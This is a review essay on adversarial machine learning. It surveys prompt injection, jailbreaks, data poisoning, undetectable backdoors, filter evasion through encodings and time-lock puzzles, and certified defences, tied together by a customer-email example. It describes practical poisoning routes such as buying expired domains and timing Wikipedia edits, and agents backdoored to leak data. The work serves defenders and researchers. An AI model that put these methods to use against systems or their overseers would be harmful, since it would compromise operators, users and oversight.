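# Attacks and defences across the machine learning lifecycle: which is ahead, how it is measured, and what risk remains

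## What can be attacked at each stage, and what it means for attacks to be ahead

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from mail that people have labelled, and a large language model learns from a vast body of text how to continue text, answer questions and summarise. Learning from examples allows attacks that ordinary programs do not face. An attacker can tamper with the examples, query the finished model until its answers reveal the examples it learned from, or write an input that makes it misbehave. Adversarial machine learning studies these attacks and the defences against them.

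*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers predictive systems, which assign a label or a number to an input, and generative systems, which produce text or images. Vassilev and colleagues find effective attacks at every stage of the lifecycle, from design to real-world operation. They do not cover conventional break-ins, such as using a stolen password to open the server where a model sits.

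Vassilev and colleagues "deliberately" leave aside how organisations should decide about building or using AI systems, given the attacks and the limits of the defences, though a buyer would probably ask this first. They also make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the application. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition for comment. It focuses on agents, which are systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions with software tools.

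### One company, three stages

Suppose a company that sells household appliances wants a language model to handle its customer email. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and change. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on several years of its own correspondence. Then it opens the model to customers, first through a chat page and later through the mailbox, where the model reads incoming mail, looks up orders, drafts replies and issues small refunds.

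Development covers collecting data, training and importing components. Deployment begins when the company releases the trained model or opens it to queries. Use means running the model on inputs from people, files and websites. Vassilev and colleagues mostly distinguish only between training and deployment. Treating use separately helps here because a rival who wants to copy the model and a fraudster who wants an undeserved refund need different things and face different defences.

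During development the main attack is poisoning, in which someone corrupts training data or model parameters so that the trained model misbehaves. The appliance company is exposed through both its fine-tuning data and its base model. The fine-tuning data are emails from strangers, so anyone who has written to the company has supplied training examples. The base model learned from text that other people collected from the web. Publishers of training sets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new content there.

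A poisoner may want to make the model fail in general or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase, is present. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived later fine-tuning or additional safety training, so the company cannot rely on its own training to remove a backdoor from a model it downloaded. For predictive systems, they note, an attacker normally needs to control both the training data, to plant the backdoor, and a later input, to trigger it. That is usually difficult, but in this case the attacker can do both by sending email.

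Once the model is open to queries, attackers can try to learn things from its answers. In model extraction, they use the answers to copy the model's parameters or abilities, often so that they can prepare further attacks on the copy in private. In membership inference, they work out whether a given record, such as one customer's complaint about a faulty oven, was in the training data. A related attack gets the model to reproduce passages of that data. If the company also publishes its fine-tuned model, anyone can retrain it to remove its refusals.

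Attacks on a model in use come through its inputs. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, as when a fraudster disguises a scam email to get past the spam filter in front of the model. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model give output its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them against the intent of its user or operator.

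Vassilev and colleagues attribute prompt injection to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, and compare this to the flaw behind decades-old attacks on databases. Their examples fit the appliance company well. An injected message could make a mail assistant forward certain emails to the attacker, or send the malicious message to everyone in the contact list, so that it spreads like a worm.

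| Stage | Attack | What the attacker must control | Defences that prevent or detect | Defences that limit damage or help recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Data poisoning | Some of the training examples | Checking downloads for tampering; filtering examples | Treating model output as untrusted; retraining on clean data |
| Development | Poisoned model or component | Parameters or code that the company imports | Provenance records; scans of model files; searches for backdoors | Narrow permissions; replacing the model |
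| Deployment | Model extraction | Queries | Query limits; less detailed outputs; alerts on odd query patterns | Closing the account |
| Deployment | Membership inference, extraction of training data | Queries | Training methods that bound what one record can reveal | Removing personal details before training |
| Deployment | Removal of refusals | Parameters, or a fine-tuning service | Keeping parameters private; vetting users of the service | Leaving dangerous material out of training |
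| Use | Evasion | The input to a classifier | Training on adversarial examples; certified methods | Sending doubtful cases to a person |
| Use | Jailbreak | The user's own messages | Safety training; filters on inputs and outputs | Banning the user; patching |
| Use | Prompt injection | An email, file or web page that the model reads | Training to rank sources of instructions; injection detectors | Narrow permissions; revoking access |

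### Prevent, detect, limit, recover

Preventive defences are meant to make the attack fail. The company can check a downloaded dataset against its publisher's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. It can also train its model to ignore instructions in customers' mail.

Detection aims to notice an attack in time to act. The company might run a second model that reads incoming mail and flags suspicious messages. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop in May 2026 concluded that ordinary security monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection or changes in a model's behaviour. More than 400 practitioners took part, and the conclusion is their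 judgement, not a measured miss rate.

Limiting the damage starts with assuming that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants. The company caps refunds at $50, lets the model see only the orders of the customer who wrote, and requires a person to approve anything else. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems on this assumption because current defences against prompt injection do not fully protect them. NIST staff took a similar approach in ten tenets for managing the identity of agents, published in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets hold that an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and that what it may do should be separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

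Recovery looks the least mature. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes guidance that NIST still plans to write, covering incidents that involve training data, models, agents and the supply chain. The workshop noted that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services, and that a model may respond differently the second time, which makes an incident hard to reconstruct. The company can reverse a refund, but some losses are permanent, such as the leak of a secret email.

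Prevention and detection both depend to some degree on anticipating the attacker, but a refund cap holds however clever the email is, provided that ordinary software enforces the cap and the model cannot change it.

### Which attacker, and which test

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For the appliance company, one threat model might be a fraudster who wants undeserved refunds, knows which base model the company chose, can send any number of emails and will spend a weekend on the attack.

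What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much they know about the system. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters. A researcher who downloads a model, for example, can calculate how each change of wording shifts its output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, as a customer does when writing to the company and reading the replies. Grey-box attacks lie in between, and the appliance company faces these because its base model is public but its fine-tuned version is not. Attacks developed on an open-weight model can transfer to closed ones, so the public base model can help an attacker. Most real attackers lack full white-box access to a company's system, but testers assume it to learn the worst case.

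The choice of test matters at least as much. A static test runs a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. For example, the company might replay a thousand published injection emails and count the failures. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence. For example, a hired tester might learn how the company marks customers' text and write an email to get around the marking.

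Measured attack success can differ greatly between static and adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents that use tools. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. Against the benchmark's static attacks, the attack success rate (here the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker's goal is reached) was as low as 1%. When an automated search repeatedly revised the injected text, the rate rose above 95% for both defences. A company that chose either defence based only on the static result would have had almost no protection against a determined attacker.

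### Three meanings of "outpace"

People who say that attacks outpace defences may mean that published defences fail against the best known attacks, that the effort needed for a successful attack is falling (or at least not rising despite defenders' work), or that harm from real attacks is growing. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The easiest claim to support is that attacks break published defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same pattern in evasion research, where researchers tested defences against weak attackers and stronger attacks later defeated them.

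None of this shows how much effort a break takes. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources and say they were not studying how hard each defence is to break. If a defence lengthened an attack from five minutes to a day on a cluster of processors, it would still count as broken. This standard is reasonable because needing a day of rented hardware is much weaker protection than cryptography gives. But the extra day may be enough to protect the appliance company, since hardly anyone will go to that trouble for a $50 refund. Vassilev and colleagues similarly point out that testing before release can close off enough routes to make an attack harder than would-be attackers are willing or able to attempt.

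Attacks can also come to take less effort without any further defence being broken, for example when someone packages a known attack as a free tool. Vassilev and colleagues mention open-source tools for poisoning image data, which were meant to help artists protect their copyright but could also make large-scale attacks easier.

Harm depends on factors that laboratory tests leave out, including how many people attack, what the model can access and whether anyone notices. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Such attackers can do more damage over time without any advance in attack research. Harm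 can grow even while defences improve, if companies connect models to mailboxes faster than they secure them.

Conversely, every published defence might fail in adaptive tests while losses stay small, because attackers find stolen passwords easier to use or because the models they could fool have little power to act. Vassilev and colleagues say that the sophistication and impacts of attacks "have been increasing steadily", but the real-world evasion cases they list are single episodes, which can't establish a rate of growth. I put much more weight on their account of which attacks work than on their claim about the trend.

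### Why the defender starts behind, and what helps

The defender has to commit first. The appliance company chooses its model, filters and permissions, and the fraudster then studies them. The company has to handle every email safely because the fraudster needs only one that works. This is why Vassilev and colleagues say a defence must hold against attacks nobody has yet foreseen, and want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They add that current evaluations may underestimate what someone with more time, resources or luck could find. Theoretical results also point to limits on what some defences can achieve.

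However, a company that runs its own model can respond to attacks. It can patch a weakness, monitor traffic, ban accounts and restrict access by limiting queries, returning less detail or checking who its users are. A fraudster who needs 500 attempts to find a wording that works leaves 500 emails in the log. Experiments that give the attacker a fixed defence and a large budget leave out most of this. That is sensible for measuring the defence alone, but pessimistic as a forecast for a closely watched service. NIST (2026) presents a mathematical proof, which extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

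The value of these advantages depends on the attack. A ban hurts a jailbreaker who loses a paid account, but it barely affects someone who can send the next injection from a new address. Monitoring helps only if somebody reacts in time, and according to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can respond. If the company publishes its fine-tuned model, it can patch its own copy, but it cannot patch, monitor or withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

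## What can be proved about attacks and defences

An experiment covers only the attacks that somebody tried, while a proof can cover every attack that fits a stated description, including attacks nobody has invented yet. After watching many defences fail, some researchers turned to certified guarantees, which are proofs that no attack within stated limits can succeed. Others proved that certain defences must fail. Both kinds of result rest on assumptions, and they apply to a company's system only if it satisfies those assumptions.

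### Small changes to an image

Suppose the appliance company asks for a photograph of the damage before it pays a refund, and an image classifier sorts the photographs into "damaged" and "intact". A fraudster could photograph an intact oven and change the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, but enough that the classifier labels it "damaged". Randomized smoothing limits this attack. The method already existed when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how much protection it gives, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

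The company makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and has its ordinary classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve, and the company chooses its width, σ (sigma).

The fraudster's faint changes move the whole cloud of noisy copies a little way. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so if "intact" won by a wide margin before, a small shift cannot overturn it. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier for which such a shift does the most damage, and calculated how far the attacker would have to go even then. The smoothed answer cannot change within a radius of

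R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. R falls to 0.64 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero if they are equal.

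The radius measures the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each.

The formula requires no assumption about the classifier inside, which can be as large and complicated as the company likes. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the company estimates it from the noisy copies and accepts a small, chosen chance that the certificate is wrong. The larger cost is accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

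| Radius | Correct, with a certificate at this radius | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate covers only faint changes. Cropping, one of the tricks that fooled the phishing detector, usually changes a photograph far more than any radius in the table allows. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so smoothing can certify a mistake if the classifier mislabels the untouched photograph. Email is harder to certify because it has no obvious counterpart to a faint change in brightness. Adding one word can reverse a message's meaning, as when "refund approved" becomes "refund not approved".

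### The influence of a single record

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure that gives a guarantee against membership inference by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. For any two datasets that differ in a single record, and any set of possible trained models, the probability that training on one dataset produces a model in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability for the other, plus δ. Here ε (epsilon) sets how much influence a record may have, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure.

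Now suppose an attacker guesses whether one customer's complaint was in the training data. The true positive rate is how often the attacker says yes when the complaint was there, and the false positive rate is how often they say yes when it was not. The two cases differ by one record, so the definition applies directly:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

If the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1% and δ is negligible, an ε of 1 means the attacker can correctly identify at most 2.7% of the records that were in the data, which is little better than guessing. With an ε of 4, the limit is 55%. With an ε of 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the formula gives a limit far above 100%. Applying the definition to the guess "no" gives a lower limit, but it is still 99.97%. A company that trains with an ε of 8 can truthfully call its model differentially private, but it has proved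 almost nothing about this attack. The attack may still do badly in practice, but that has to be tested by experiment.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the unit of protection. If the company applies the definition to single emails with an ε of 1, the ε for a customer who has written ten emails is 10.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each record can change the model in a training step, then adding noise to the step. The limit also weakens poisoned examples, as *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out, but models trained this way perform worse.

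### Outvoting poisoned data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a more direct guarantee against poisoning. Suppose the company trains a classifier to route incoming mail, using past emails as examples. The method divides those emails into, say, 250 groups, trains a separate classifier on each group, and has the classifiers vote on every new email. A hash function computes a number from each email's own content, and that number determines the email's group, so an attacker who adds emails cannot move anyone else's email to a different group.

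Each added email goes into one group, so it can corrupt at most one classifier. If 171 classifiers vote "complaint" and 60 vote "refund request", an attacker must switch 56 votes to change the result, so the company can certify the result against up to 55 inserted or deleted emails. This limit is roughly half the winning margin. Altering an existing email counts as two changes, because it is equivalent to deleting one email and inserting another.

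The size of the guarantee varies widely with the task. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 500 insertions or deletions. The figure was 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each voter learns from only a small part of the data, which is probably enough to recognise a digit but not to tell a cat from a dog. If the attacker can change only labels, a variant of the method certifies half the images against over 600 changes on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10.

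There may not be much room to improve on voting among models trained on separate partitions of the data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the voters learn as efficiently as possible from their data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that partition voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

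Nine is a small number for the appliance company because emails cost nothing to send. The company could also hardly afford to train 250 language models. Vassilev and colleagues list extending certified poisoning defences to very large models as an unsolved problem.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Voting does not help if the attacker trained the whole model, and the company cannot rule this out because it did not watch the publisher train its base model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to tell any applicant how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier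 approves the loan.

One of their constructions can be applied to any model, but it hides the tampering only from an inspector who can query the model and cannot read its parameters. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Finding even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original would amount to forging a signature.

Another backdoor construction is undetectable even to an inspector who has the parameters and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Distinguishing the result from a clean model would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. However, the proof covers only the random Fourier features method and networks with a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes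 that the construction was published without a test on a real architecture, and that a later one for arbitrary networks depends on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can detect their 2022 backdoors if the proof's cryptographic assumptions hold. Vassilev and colleagues overstate this result by calling the backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", which would mean that even unlimited computing power could not reveal them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does present backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however long it runs, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to extend provable undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers. These results do not establish whether anyone has planted such a backdoor in a model that people download. They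 also do not establish how well detectors find cruder backdoors, though experiments have measured this.

An attacker who can only contribute training examples is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training installs such a rule, it has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples and full access to the model and its training procedure can run the same procedure to obtain a working copy of the rule. For the same reason, poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

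Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was easy to learn, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither rose above chance.

The result favours the defender, but its scope is narrow. It covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and may only get them from red teaming or after an incident. An attacker who uses the trigger once leaves only one example. The proof also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key. At the appliance company, strangers write the emails and staff write the replies, so the proof may well not cover an attacker who poisons the data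 through the wording of emails.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor might still try to disable it by training the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that their signature-based backdoor can survive this. They also considered adding noise to inputs, as randomized smoothing does. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be, and a trainer who knows the planned noise can design the backdoor to withstand it. The buyer could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm with honestly generated random numbers. That adds a lot of computation, and it does not suit a buyer who is paying for the trainer's expertise in choosing the algorithm.

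*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes removing the effects of an attack without having to detect it, and compares this to washing your hands whether or not you can see germs. Its example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. Suppose n is 100 and you want 27 + 15, which may be one of the bad inputs. Instead of asking for it directly, you can pick a random number, such as 61, and ask for 27 + 61, which is 88, and 15 − 61, which is 54 modulo 100. You then ask for 88 + 54, which gives 42. Every question now looks random, so an attacker doesn't benefit from having corrupted the original one. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, and repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the majority result makes an error very unlikely.

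Smoothing queries the model at points close to the original input, and a malicious trainer can corrupt the model's outputs throughout that region without a noticeable loss of overall accuracy. The 2024 method instead queries points spread across the ordinary range of inputs, where an accurate model must be right at most points. It also needs no access to the parameters.

The method works only if the right answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. A simple credit score might qualify, but nobody has shown that good replies to customers' emails have such a structure. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the idea could work on real models.

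### Detecting altered inputs

Many defences against evasion try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this is not much easier than classifying them correctly. He showed how to turn a detector that handles all changes up to some distance into a classifier that handles all changes up to half that distance.

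If the detector rejects an altered photograph, the new classifier searches within half the original distance of it for any image that the detector accepts, and gives the photograph that image's label. At least one such image exists, because the unaltered photograph is within that range. Any image the search finds is also within the full original distance of the unaltered photograph, where a detector that works as claimed never accepts a wrong label.

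Tramèr uses this result to test whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. The result does not prove that good detectors are impossible, and it does not give a practical way to build classifiers, because the search would take far too long to run on a real network. The best classifiers at the time were right on about 79% of CIFAR-10 images under changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel. A claim that a detector reaches 90% under changes of up to 8 levels implies a classifier with 90% at 4 levels, which would have been a breakthrough. The claims for 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined implied robustness far beyond the state of the art, and other researchers later broke many of those detectors completely.

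### Prompts that bring out bad behaviour

Safety training makes bad outputs rare but may not remove the model's ability to produce them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, which has a small weight α. Each ill-behaved sentence in a prompt is evidence that the text comes from the ill-behaved component, so it increases that component's weight in what follows. A parameter β measures how strong this evidence is, per sentence. They prove that an attacker can make the model behave almost entirely like the ill-behaved component with a prompt of length

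(log(1/α) + log(1/tolerance) + log 4) / β

where the tolerance is how closely the behaviour has to match. Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for the models they studied. Take 30, which corresponds to odds of about one in ten trillion, with a β of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1. The attacker then needs between three and four sentences. Making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer adds less than one more sentence.

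Some defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, increases the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's refusals, which count as evidence of good behaviour. Choosing the best of n answers adds only log(n)/β to the required length. A strict limit on prompt length could in principle stop the attack.

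The theorem's demanding assumption is that the model is a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, but the theorem also requires the ill-behaved component to stay bad whatever the prompt and to remain clearly different from the good one. Vassilev and colleagues omit these conditions when they summarise the result as applying to any behaviour that a model has some probability of showing. The supporting experiments used Llama 2 models from 2023 and traits such as agreeableness, so they don't establish that a few sentences will extract expert knowledge from a current model. The theorem also does not cover filters outside the model.

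### Filters around the model

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a company screening a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably judge the outputs by their meaning. If a user can have the model write its answer in a code, a harmless-looking answer might be a harmful one in disguise, because any acceptable text stands for an unacceptable one under some code. A filter that doesn't know which codes the user knows must therefore block every output or none.

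Glukhov and colleagues also link the filtering of programs to Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. They admit that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. The argument from codes does apply, but it assumes a model that can carry out any transformation the user describes. They noted that models in 2023 often made mistakes in such transformations, though tools that run code could compensate. A user can also split a forbidden request into harmless pieces and assemble the answers, which defeats a filter that judges each answer separately.

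They propose treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring. They also mention restricting outputs to a pre-approved set, which would make the system much less useful. The appliance company might accept that limit for some of its mail, since a few dozen standard replies could cover most questions about delivery dates.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues study filters that have less computing power than the model they guard. Such filters are common because companies do not want to pay for two large models on every request. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not, so the filter cannot tell the prompt from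 an innocent one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they constructed for the proof may behave in a contrived way.

Ball and colleagues also prove a version of their result for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. This version applies only to outputs whose harm is hard to judge, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. Their result on prompts does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but they argue that a company with a trusted filter that strong would have little reason to use the untrusted model.

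*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) addresses defences against prompt injection that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. It assumes that the defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and that it is continuous, meaning that similar prompts stay similar after rewriting. If prompts lie along a line, with the safe ones to the left of a boundary, a continuous defence that leaves every point to the left in place must also leave the boundary point in place. Under a further condition on how steeply danger rises beyond the boundary, a whole region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe after rewriting. The proof does not cover systems that can reject a prompt, so it does not apply if the company sends doubtful emails to a member of staff instead of rewriting them.

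### From a possible attack to a likely one

Most of these impossibility results show that a successful attack exists, but not how hard it would be to find one against a particular company. Testing before release can therefore still deter attackers by making attacks harder to find. But Vassilev and colleagues conclude that organisations may need measures beyond testing, such as the refund cap, when a model has potentially harmful capabilities or people rely on it for high-stakes decisions.

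Checking whether a theorem's assumptions hold in a deployed system is often hard. Nobody can separate a language model into its good and bad components, so Wolf and colleagues had to use fine-tuned models as stand-ins. A differential privacy guarantee can fail because the code that adds the noise has a bug, or because a company used the same data again elsewhere without counting the added privacy loss. Engineers in avionics and cryptography verify that some systems match their mathematical descriptions. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this is so expensive that they mainly do it where regulators require it, and the techniques cannot yet handle today's large models.

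An attack that relies on contrived assumptions can still matter in practice. Ball and colleagues cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The warning is fair, but one famous case doesn't show how often such flaws lead to thefts.

The theorems also don't estimate how many people will attack or how skilled they will be. Cohen and colleagues' certificate covers any change to an input within a given radius, but a fraudster may instead send a photograph of somebody else's broken oven. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate and still lose money to attacks it doesn't cover.

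## Experiments on development: poisoned data and hidden backdoors

The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues require a skilled attacker who controls training. Most attackers would have to use cruder methods, such as slipping poisoned examples into the data. Researchers have trained thousands of models with backdoors to find out how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, whether later training removes the effect, and how well scanners distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

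### From a planted example to a triggered answer

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A developer trains a small language model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker alters some of the training examples by putting an odd phrase before the question and changing the answer to agree with the user. The trained model then corrects most people who think the capital of Peru is Quito, but it agrees with anyone who starts with the phrase. Researchers call the phrase the trigger and the behaviour it activates the payload.

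Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its output more like the examples. The trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so the model gets almost no training to ignore it from clean examples. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they hardly ever contain the trigger either. In this example, the attack success rate is the share of triggered questions on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion. For a working backdoor, this rate is close to 100%, while accuracy on untriggered questions stays at its pre-attack level of about 88%.

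*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors with a more damaging payload, which makes an agent leak data through its tools, in models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time. Triggers of two or more words activated by accident on at most 0.3% of ordinary queries, and the models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

### Who controls text and images from the web

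To build a web-scale dataset, one group compiles a list of web addresses, thousands of site owners control the content at those addresses, and developers download it months or years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this divided control and the delay before download.

Carlini and colleagues' first attack is to buy expired domains that a dataset still lists and replace the images there. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. They bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

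They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 of its images (0.00025%), all from domains they could have bought for a total of $1,000. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time, and made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

The second attack targets the Wikipedia snapshots that many developers train on. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia takes these snapshots twice a month and copies pages in a predictable order. If an attacker edits a page just before it is copied, the malicious edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverts it. From past edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's pages. They expect the real figure to be lower, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks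 abusive IP addresses.

To look for signs that someone had already used the first attack, Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for images that had changed after a domain got a new owner. They found one such domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements.

### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner must control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, attacking larger models would take more poisoned documents, because they train on more text. The AI developer Anthropic carried out the study with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body.

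The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model learned from about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

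Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

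The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totalled 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the standard amount of training text for each model. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if the old figure of 0.1% were right.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
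| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

One person could write 250 documents, but getting 155,000 into a training set would take a large campaign. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow. Developers collect text from more places to train larger models, which gives an attacker more chances to insert poisoned text, and the number of documents the attacker needs barely changes.

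The pattern held for other payloads. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training.

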